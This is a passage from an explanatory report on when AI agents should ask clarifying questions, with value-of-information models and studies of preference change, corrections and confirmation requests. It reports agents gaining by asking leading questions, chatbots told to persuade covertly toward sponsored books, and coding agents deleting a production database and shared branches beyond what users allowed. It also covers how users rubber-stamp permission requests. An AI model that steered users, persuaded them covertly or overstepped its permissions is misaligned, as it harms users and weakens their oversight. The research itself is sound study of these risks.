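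The guarantee still holds if we judge outcomes by what users wanted before the question, provided the agent knows how many users change their minds because of it. The 14 changed replies then count as ordinary wrong answers, and the formula for unequal errors gives 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16. If more than 43% of the users who wanted A changed their minds, following the answers would do harm, but the agent could ignore them.

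Checking the answers afterwards would not reveal these 14 errors, because all 14 users are content with the cheapest ticket. MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site, describes research in which intentions matched purchases 58% more closely among people who had answered a survey than among similar people who had not. An agent that estimates r from what its users do next will therefore trust their answers too much.

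The choice of standard matters most when the agent is already confident:

| Agent's confidence in A (p) | Net value by wants after | Net value by wants before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.13 |

By later wants, the agent should ask until its confidence reaches 0.95. By earlier wants, it should stop at about 0.79.

A shift of 20% is near the top of the plausible range. By a standard conversion, raising the share who want B from 30% to 44% takes an effect size (d) of about 0.33, which is close to the average for purchases before correcting for publication bias.

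| Effect size | Source | Share of A-wanters moved | Gain by wants before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Wood and colleagues, purchases | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0.24 | Wood and colleagues, all tests | 14% | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | Wood and colleagues, corrected | 9% | 0.24 |
| 0.06 | Miles and colleagues, all trials | 3% | 0.28 |
| About 0 | Miles and colleagues, preregistered trials | 0% | 0.30 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the whole effect is to move people from A to B. Most of the studies measured whether people did something at all, not which of two things they chose, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale.

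### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in photographs, then saw their choice again and explained it. In some trials, the experimenters had secretly swapped the photographs. According to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. When they missed a swap, many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

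Wu repeated the test with 50 people who compared pairs of AI responses, a task that companies use to train language models. Participants missed 91% of 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

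The swaps can also change what people later remember and prefer. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered some of the answers people had given to a set of statements. When participants had not noticed the alteration, 68% of the answers they later remembered had moved toward the altered answer. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. Wu cites other experiments in which swapped faces influenced later choices and reversed political answers shifted voting intentions.

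*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* examines a statistical flaw in some research on how choosing changes preferences. Ratings are noisy, so a choice between two equally rated items partly reveals which one the person already preferred. Later ratings will then seem to move towards the chosen item even if the person's preferences haven't changed. Experiments can avoid this by assigning the "choice" at random. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports one such experiment, in which 22 people gave higher ratings to faces they had picked blindly, even after learning that the pick was random.

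For an agent, the danger is a faulty summary. If a user says "refundable" and the agent later writes "You told me you wanted the cheapest fare", the user may accept this and even explain why they wanted it. At the detection rate in Wu's study, users would object to 9 of every 100 misrecorded answers read back to them. Travellers would probably catch more errors when spending their own money with a price in front of them, but an agent should still quote the user's own words and not treat silence as confirmation.

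### Evidence from language-model assistants

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's questions changed people's preferences. In the paper's method, GATE, GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they liked, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. Participants then judged a set of test cases. For each case, the researchers compared the share of these participants who said yes with the share among people who had written a paragraph about their preferences instead of being questioned. The two shares were generally close, and the researchers found no sign that the questions had influenced anyone.

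This is some evidence against large shifts in one direction, but it doesn't rule out smaller shifts or ones that cancel out. If ten people moved from yes to no and ten from no to yes, the shares would stay the same. The comparison group had also put its preferences into words, which may have changed them too. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic. With 25 people in each of two groups and opinion evenly divided, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

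Deliberate persuasion by a model has a much larger effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so 20% of random picks would be sponsored.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
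| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The five models that played the chatbot, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had similar effects. Persuasion swayed far more people than the order of the options did, and the labels made no statistically clear difference.

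Ordinary conversation has mixed effects on what people want. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed what people decided. But *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from AI shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it. Participants in that trial talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks.

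The fare agent's plain question is most like the questions in GATE and the neutral listing in the bookshop, so the lower rows of the effect-size table are probably the better guide to its effect, but these results do not show that leading questions are safe.

### Why an agent may gain by steering

Suppose the refundable fare is always available, but the cheapest fare sells out one time in five before the agent can book it. Users who want A get a value of 1, and users who want B get 0.8 on average. With a neutral question and truthful answers, average satisfaction is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94.

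Now the agent asks "Would you like to be protected if your plans change?", and half of the users who wanted B switch to wanting A. Satisfaction with the final booking rises to 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.97. But it falls to 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.82 if we judge the booking by what users wanted before the question.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train the agent on users' final ratings, the training favours the leading question by 0.03 per booking, just as it would favour a faster search. The ratings would not reveal the problem. In the bookshop experiment, people were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar, however hard the chatbot had pushed it.

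Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this incentive. A standard decision model has a single reward function, which scores every action in every situation. Theirs gives the person a changeable state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action a by the AI in situation s affects both the next situation and the person's next state:

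T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first theory at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans more than two steps ahead, its best plan is to convert him. They also prove a general version for a class of problems with two possible reward functions. If the changed person's average rating is higher than any the unchanged person would give, a long enough planning period always makes the change worthwhile.

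A shorter planning period removes only some of these incentives. An agent that plans one step ahead still gains from clickbait, because users come to distrust the site only later. Dong and colleagues' agent plans one question ahead and treats users' wants as fixed, so it would not try to change them. But training on ratings could still teach such an agent to ask leading questions, and in the fare example a single leading question is enough to change what the user wants.

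### Which wants should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging an AI that can change the people it serves and find a serious objection to each. The table paraphrases their names for the standards.

| Standard | Wants that count | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people early to collect high ratings later |
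| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores everything the person wanted before |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Locks people in, and may leave them miserable later |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| No influence allowed | Current wants, whose course the AI must leave unchanged | May permit almost no action |
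| One step | Those at the current step, ignoring the future | Manipulation can pay off in one step |
| Privileged | One set chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The initial standard can give the wrong verdict, even though it sounds safest. Suppose the agent's question leads a user to discover that the "refundable" ticket returns only airline credit. The user switches to the cheapest ticket for a good reason, but the standard counts this as a mistake. The standard also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his first wish would make him a poet and keep him in that life.

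A third possibility is to count the wants that users would endorse on reflection, which is one version of the privileged standard. The right ticket is then the one the user would endorse, whether or not the agent asks. If a share e of the 14 users who moved would endorse their new choice, the gain from asking is

0.16 + 0.28e

If none of them would, the gain is 0.16, the same as by earlier wants. If all of them would, the gain is 0.44, more than by either of the other standards, because without the question those 14 users would have received a ticket they would have rejected on reflection. The same 14 changes of mind either subtract 0.14 from the 0.30 or add 0.14 to it. The objection is that someone must decide what counts as reflection, and an agent that guides the reflection can influence its result.

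In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person deciding for the future should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. If the user's wants before the question get weight w and their wants after it get 1 − w, the fare question is worth 0.30 − 0.14w, or 0.23 with equal weights. At p = 0.9, the agent should ask only if w is below about 0.28.

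Giving weight to both the user's earlier and later wants also reduces the incentive to steer the user. The leading question about protection has a value of 0.03 judged by the later wants and −0.12 judged by the earlier ones, so it no longer has a positive value once w, the weight on the earlier wants, reaches 0.2. However, no measurement can set w, and the question may also change the user's opinion of the right weight.

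For a booking, the agent can often avoid choosing between the user's earlier and later wants. It can calculate the average gain judged by each, and ask only if both gains exceed the cost of asking. This applies the idea of unambiguous improvement to averages, so some individual users may still lose. With m = 0.2, the agent would ask when p is 0.7 but not when it is 0.8. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any standard is correct everywhere, but point out that people often help one another acceptably without settling the question.

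### Telling steering from reflection

A question can lead someone to reconsider for good reasons. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) followed people who discussed their future medical care with an AI agent over five rounds. Their tolerance for pain was mostly stable, but their concern about cost fluctuated, especially after scenarios about money or dependence on others. Someone who has never considered what years of care would cost their family has good reason to reconsider. It is unclear from the changed ratings alone whether people reconsidered for such a reason or the scenarios just made them focus more on cost.

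*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a model's influence with that of deliberative polling, a process many people consider fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers record the participants' opinions before and afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier polls, and the rest discussed travel.

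The conversations about policy tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The travel conversations did not, so the shift came from discussing the issue and not just from talking to a chatbot. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but talking to a model did not. Hewitt and colleagues warn that a model might move people in the same direction as the polls through a different process.

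A travel company could run a small version of this test. Some users would read both sets of ticket rules at their own pace before choosing, and others would answer the agent's question. If 40% of each group chose the cheapest ticket, the question would look like a quicker way to reach the same decision, but if 40% of the readers and 60% of the others chose it, the question would look like steering.

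Another test is to tell users how the agent may have influenced them and let them reconsider. Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after persuasion, compared with 1.2 after an ordinary search. About a third had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up. But participants could only swap the book for a dollar, and some who kept it might have preferred a different book.

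### Neutral wording, random order and an unasked group

Neutral wording is probably the most effective precaution. When sponsored books were listed first, replacing neutral descriptions with persuasion raised their share from 26.8% to 61.2%. Even small changes in wording may matter. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the preferences people gave shifted slightly when only the question was reworded, although each version had just nine participants.

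In their planning experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave each option in a clarifying question both a benefit and a drawback. For the fares, this could be "€130, with your money back if you cancel" and "€100, with nothing back if you cancel". This wording prevents a slanted description, but it doesn't prevent the question-behaviour effect, which plain questions also cause. It also doesn't stop users from checking the agent's plan less carefully after they have answered.

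Randomising the order of the options spreads the influence across them but doesn't remove it. Suppose listing a ticket first leads 10% of the users who wanted the other one to switch. The neutral listing in the bookshop had an effect of about this size.

| Listed first | Users moved, out of 100 | Gain by wants before |
|---|---|---|
| Always refundable | 3 from B to A | 0.27 |
| Always cheapest | 7 from A to B | 0.23 |
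| Random order | 1.5 from B to A, 3.5 from A to B | 0.25 |

Listing the agent's guess first does slightly better than a random order, but only because it pushes people towards the more common preference. A random order stops the agent from favouring one ticket and lets the developer measure the effect of order by comparing how well the refundable ticket sells when it comes first and when it comes second.

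To measure the effect of asking at all, the developer needs a group of users whom the agent does not ask. This fits Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence as a change from how a person's wants would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The charity experiment included such a group, who made their decision without discussing it with anyone. A travel company could send a random share of users straight to the ordinary booking page and compare what they buy with what the other users buy. The page's design and the order of its options can also influence users, so the comparison would show the effect of the question relative to the page, not relative to no influence.

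Detecting a small shift takes many users. The company needs about 180 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 44% in the share who choose the cheapest ticket. It needs about 960 per group for a rise to 36%, the size implied by the corrected average of Wood and colleagues, and more than 6,000 for a rise to 32%, which is roughly what the health trials suggest.

Comparing groups also misses changes that cancel out, as in the GATE study. Asking each user before and after the conversation would reveal them, but the first question might itself change what the user wants. The developer can check for this by asking only half of the users beforehand and comparing the two halves' final tickets.

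## Can the agent act first and rely on the user to correct it?

An agent can book the refundable ticket without asking and let the user object after seeing it. An objection gives the agent as much information as an answer would, since a user who says "I wanted the cheap one" has named the fare they want. Only users who got the wrong ticket have to say anything, and they are reacting to a real ticket, which helps people who work out what they want by looking at options. But a user who doesn't notice the mistake won't correct it.

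### What a correction is worth

Suppose users notice a wrong booking with probability d, and fixing it costs 0.1. The agent is right with probability p = 0.7 if it books the refundable fare straight away. If it asks first, at a cost of 0.05, and follows the reply, it is right with probability r = 0.85. Either way, the user may still catch a mistake afterwards:

value of acting first = p + (1 − p) · d · 0.9

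value of asking first = r − 0.05 + (1 − r) · d · 0.9

| Share of mistakes users notice (d) | Act first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.935 |
| 80% | 0.916 | 0.908 |
| 30% | 0.781 | 0.841 |
| 0% | 0.700 | 0.800 |

Acting first is better than asking if users notice more than about 74% of mistakes. It can be better even when users' answers are perfect. Asking is then worth 0.95, while acting first is worth 0.97 if users notice every mistake, because every user has to answer a question but only the 30% who get the wrong ticket have to correct it.

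The agent must also interpret silence. If the user says nothing after it books the refundable fare, the probability that they wanted that fare rises from 0.70 to 0.92 when d is 0.8, but only to 0.77 when d is 0.3. An agent that records silence as approval will store a wrong preference for 8% of silent users in the first case and 23% in the second.

### How REVOIR values corrections

Earlier methods for deciding when to ask generally assumed that the conversation ended once the agent acted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues dropped this assumption in their VOI agent, which they call REVOIR. For each intent the user might have, REVOIR simulates the correction that such a user would give, updates its belief and drafts a second action. It then calculates

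value of acting = expected value of the first action + P(correction) × (value of the second action − cost of the correction)

The agent asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting first and letting the user correct the result. The value of asking also takes corrections into account, because the user can still correct whatever the agent does after getting an answer.

REVOIR does not estimate how often users notice mistakes. To save computation, it sets P(correction) to 1 minus the weight of the most likely intent, which would be 0.3 in the fare example. This is also the probability that the booking is wrong, so the shortcut assumes that users notice every mistake (d = 1). An agent that used it would value acting at 0.970 and asking at 0.935, so it would book without asking. If users noticed only 30% of mistakes, booking would be worth 0.781 and asking 0.841.

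Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, first with the agent's answer ending the conversation and then with a simulated user who could correct the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, they repeated the test at seven limits on how many words per message the user would read or write before extra length was penalized. The table shows results for three of these limits, with correctness scored from 0 to 1.

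| Word limits (reading, writing) | Questions, answer final | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Correctness, answer final | Correctness, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 250, 125 | 4.43 | 2.23 | 1.32 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 400, 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, and its answers were slightly better. The total number of questions and corrections also fell at every limit except the smallest, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The total rose for every other method that asked questions. An agent that asked until it was confident enough went from 3.9 questions to 11.9 questions and corrections combined.

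The simulated user in this test knew the intended meaning and compared every answer with it. To see whether people would judge the same way, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed annotators 89 of the conversations along with the intended meaning. The annotators agreed with the simulator on 72, but they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it rejected. In six of these disagreements, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. Real users might well have accepted those six answers.

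### Clarifying first or explaining the failure afterwards

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, compared clarification with correction on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a computer desktop. In one condition, they rewrote each instruction beforehand to spell out what the test would check. In two others, the agent started from the original instruction and could retry up to five times after a failure. In one of these, the agent learned only that it had failed, while in the other a simulated user also explained how its work differed from what the user wanted.

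| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Instruction clarified beforehand | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Retries without an explanation | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| Retries with an explanation | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

Explaining failures worked best for all three models. The extra attempts alone account for about half of Kimi's improvement and slightly less than half of the other two's. An explanation can also address the particular misunderstanding that caused a failure, while someone who clarifies the instruction beforehand has to guess what the agent will misunderstand.

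The benchmark's checker detected every failure, so d was 1 here too. If users noticed only a share d of failed tasks, the gain from explained retries would be at most d times the gain in the table, assuming that they notice fixable failures as often as others. Clarifying beforehand would then be better whenever users noticed less than 68% of failures for GPT-5, 40% for Claude, or 21% for Kimi. These figures leave out the user's effort, which could be considerable if a task takes five explanations.

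### How often people notice

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily caught faults that made a visible check fail. When the checks passed despite a fault, participants often missed it but felt confident. Some ran only generic tests that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

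Some wrong fares are easier for users to notice than others. If the agent books a refundable ticket for a user who wanted the cheapest one, the higher price appears on the confirmation and the card statement. If it books the cheapest ticket for a user who wanted a refundable one, the booking looks fine until the user tries to cancel. Users are therefore more likely to notice a wrong fare when the agent books refundable tickets by default.

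Experts supervising agents also miss many errors. In three laboratory experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These shares are not quite values of d, because the agents caught many errors themselves, possibly before the human could.

### Users check less after answering questions

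In their planning experiment, Zheng and colleagues also measured how carefully the 180 participants checked the plans. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before seeing each plan. The plans were only about 200 words long, and each faulty plan broke a stated requirement.

| | No questions | Two questions first | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading each plan | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Unlikely |
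| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Unlikely |
| Plans for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | Yes |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Unlikely |
| Faulty plans whose broken requirement people named | 38% | 30% | Yes |
| Faulty plans whose problem people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | Yes |

Each plan had three parts, and the two questions covered two of them. When the fault was in a part they had answered a question about, people accepted 60% of the faulty plans and named the broken requirement in 23% of cases. They accepted 43% and named the requirement in 37% when the fault was in the remaining part, which is close to the results for the group that answered no questions (39% and 38%). The questions therefore seem to have reduced scrutiny mainly of the parts they covered.

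The faulty parts of the plan that the questions covered still followed the participant's answers. For example, someone who had chosen to install a smart lock themselves got a plan for doing so, but the lock would arrive after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may let such faults through because answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled, or because a plan that matches the answer looks right. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Participants who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though they did not report more trust in the assistant.

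People also did not always correct faults they noticed. Participants who later said they had noticed the problem left the faulty part unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected something and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. In the fare calculation, d therefore has to be the share of mistakes that users report, which is lower than the share they notice.

The questions did reduce requests for changes based on personal taste, from 19% of plans to 11%, presumably because the plans already suited people better. The experiment may overstate how careless people are, since nobody had to live with the apartment or the car. On the other hand, the faults it used were broken requirements, which are relatively easy to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error.

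If asking cuts d from 0.8 to 0.4 in the fare example, the value of asking first falls from 0.908 to 0.854, while acting first stays at 0.916. The experiment suggests a smaller drop in d. People objected to 61% of faulty plans when they had been asked no questions, and to 40% when they had been asked about the faulty part. At these rates, the loss of attention lowers the value of asking first from 0.882 to 0.854. Acting first is worth 0.865, so the loss is enough to make it the better choice, though only by about 0.01.

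The drop could be larger after a wrong answer. A user who clicked "cheapest" because they misunderstood "refundable" will see the ticket they asked for and still misunderstand the term. If the agent had guessed instead, the user would have seen a ticket that differed from what they thought they wanted, which would have given them a reason to look again.

### Confirmation requests that everyone approves

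A confirmation request shows the user a specific action before it happens, which seems to combine the advantages of asking and acting, but it works only if people answer differently when the action is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, since many of them ask permission before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Many people also stop reading the requests. In a 16-person study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 participants read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

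Anthropic also tested whether people would stop a dangerous command. It told 1,053 paid testers that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users would.

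Suppose one action in 20 is harmful, and users reject 13.6% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" lowers the probability of harm from 5% to 4.5%. If users reject only 5% of harmful actions, as the testers did late in a session, a "yes" lowers it to 4.9%. The agent learns almost nothing from the approval, though the user may now feel responsible for the outcome.

Confirming the fare would be equally unhelpful at these rates. If 13.6% of the users who want the cheapest ticket object to "Shall I book the refundable ticket?", and 3% of the others object by mistake, the request is worth 0.3 × 0.136 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for asking. Travellers would probably object to an unwanted ticket more often than that, because a fare is easier to understand than a command.

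*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" has approved whatever code that file contains.

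### What a high approval rate proves

A 97% approval rate can come from users who are paying attention or from users who aren't. If 3% of an agent's actions are wrong, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of requests and catch every mistake. Someone who rejects 3% of requests at random without reading them will have the same approval rate but catch only about 3% of the mistakes.

It can also be sensible for users not to read requests. If one request in 1,000 is wrong and a mistake loses 1 unit of value, reading a request carefully is worth at most 0.001 units, which may be less than the effort it takes. Never reading is a bad policy when a rare mistake would lose far more than 1 unit, because the user can't tell which request contains it without reading.

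To prove that users are inattentive, researchers need to compare how often they approve requests known to be wrong with how often they approve sound ones. Anthropic's experiment did half of this by planting dangerous commands, and the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repetition made people less attentive. In Anthropic's data from real use, people rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. But users may reject a plan only because they want something different, so the contrast doesn't prove that they read permission requests less carefully.

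Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

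Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because people who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. That argument is weak, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved, but the researchers had no measure of its quality. Showing the same reviewers equally faulty code early and late would distinguish between the two explanations. Even at the end, reviewers approved well under half of what they saw, so they were not approving everything by habit.

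Some people approve more because they supervise differently. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same study, saying that they don't intervene much more often. Either way, counting only approvals leaves out the interruptions.

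An agent can make approvals more informative by asking for fewer of them. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary and asks again only when an action would go beyond it. The user then has a reason to read each new request, because it concerns something they haven't already allowed.

### When a correction comes too late

All the values for acting first assume that the user can fix a mistake for 0.1. If nobody can fix it, noticing it adds nothing, and acting first is worth only p. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented failures involving people and AI agents. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database although he had told it to change nothing, and he learned of the deletion once it was complete. Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop or undo depends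 heavily on how much the agent does between the times it involves them, not only on the underlying model.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working, because reviewing the results doesn't reliably catch errors and some errors are irreversible. Some users already do this. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people sometimes stopped an agent before it had done anything wrong, to avoid a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors.

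The user can cancel a refundable ticket but not the cheapest one. Suppose the agent now assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting the cheapest fare. Users notice 80% of mistakes, and swapping a refundable ticket for the cheapest still reduces the payoff by 0.1.

| What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|
| Books the cheapest ticket | 0.70 |
| Books the refundable ticket | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80 |
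| Asks first and follows the reply (r = 0.85) | 0.80 + 0.105 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.88 |

If the agent acts without asking, it should book the refundable ticket even though the user probably doesn't want it, because the user can fix that mistake. Asking is better still, but some bookings will still be wrong. In 10.5% of bookings, someone who wanted the cheapest ticket gets a refundable one, which they can correct, but in another 4.5%, someone who wanted a refundable ticket gets one they can't cancel.

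Sometimes the agent can make an action reversible. Moving the folder of old drafts to a recycle bin for a month delays freeing the space, but it gives the user a month to notice that the files are gone. Similarly, holding an email for ten minutes before sending it gives the user time to cancel it. The delay has to be long enough for the user to discover the mistake, and someone who opens the drafts twice a year will not notice within a month.

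When no delay is possible, the agent needs the user's permission beforehand, and a vague request should not count as permission. Anthropic describes a user who asked its agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent began deleting the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Anthropic's automated check is designed to block such deletions, but an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

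## Do tests of asking agents include users like these?

Researchers seldom test asking agents on real people, because recruiting them for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. They mostly use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. They write down what the user wants, give this description to the simulator and hide it from the agent, then compare what the agent did with the description. This makes scoring easy, but it also gives the simulated user every property that a standard VOI model assumes.

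### What the simulator is told

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published the prompts for their test on ambiguous questions. The instructions for the simulated user include "You know what you meant", and each clarifying question comes with a statement of the intended meaning and some background text. If the background doesn't contain the answer, the simulated user has to reply "That is irrelevant."

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a similar prompt to train an agent called CIGAsk. The simulator must keep its replies under 20 words, give only the one detail the agent asked about, and push back if the question is vague. These rules limit how much the simulator says, but none allows it to be mistaken.

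| Assumption about the user | How the prompts build it in |
|---|---|
| Knows the answer | The prompt states the intent |
| Reports it correctly | The instructions tell the simulator to answer from that statement |
| Is consistent | The same statement comes with every question |
| Had the preference beforehand | Researchers write the intent before the conversation starts |
| Is unchanged by being asked | The next prompt repeats the original intent, whatever the agent has said |

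Quality checks on simulated users reinforce this by treating wrong answers as defects. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps, calls its simulator reliable because only 4 of 312 replies were incorrect. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) counts it as a failure when a simulator omits or contradicts part of the task. The shoppers in the product-search study, who answered wrongly 12% to 17% of the time, would fail both checks. This standard makes sense for testing whether an agent can carry out a request, since a simulator that misstates the goal makes a good agent look bad, but it makes less sense for testing whether the agent should have asked.

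### Calculating what each missing fact is worth

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and scheduling nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An "operator", either a person or a simulator, has the missing facts. A solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem, calculates how much each fact matters.

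A plan's loss ℓ is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best, up to 1. An agent that doesn't know whether a fact holds must choose one plan for both cases. The fact's "regret" is the worst-case loss of the safest such plan:

Δ = min over plans x of max( ℓ(x, without the fact), ℓ(x, with the fact) )

In one task, the records give vehicle 1 until 11:40 to return, but today it must be back by 10:00. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, and 0.007 for one that knows all the other missing facts. A similar deadline for vehicle 2 has zero regret in both cases, because the same plan is best with or without it. Tang and colleagues call such facts twins. They sound as important as the facts that matter, but asking about them cannot improve the plan.

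Regret differs from VOI because it doesn't use probabilities. Either fare could be entirely wrong for the user, so the fare question has a regret of 1 but a VOI of only 0.30. If a changeable ticket worth 0.85 to everyone were available, the regret would fall to 0.15. An average loss can't exceed the worst one, so a true answer is never worth more than the regret, whatever the agent believes.

Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before their first plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. A benchmark that counted every recovered fact would have given it credit for many useless questions.

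The researchers also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the correct fact, compared with 7% of replies from a simulator with an ordinary prompt. An agent that acts first and relies on corrections can work out which ticket to book from "that's wrong" if there are only two, but if there are ten, it still has nine to choose from.

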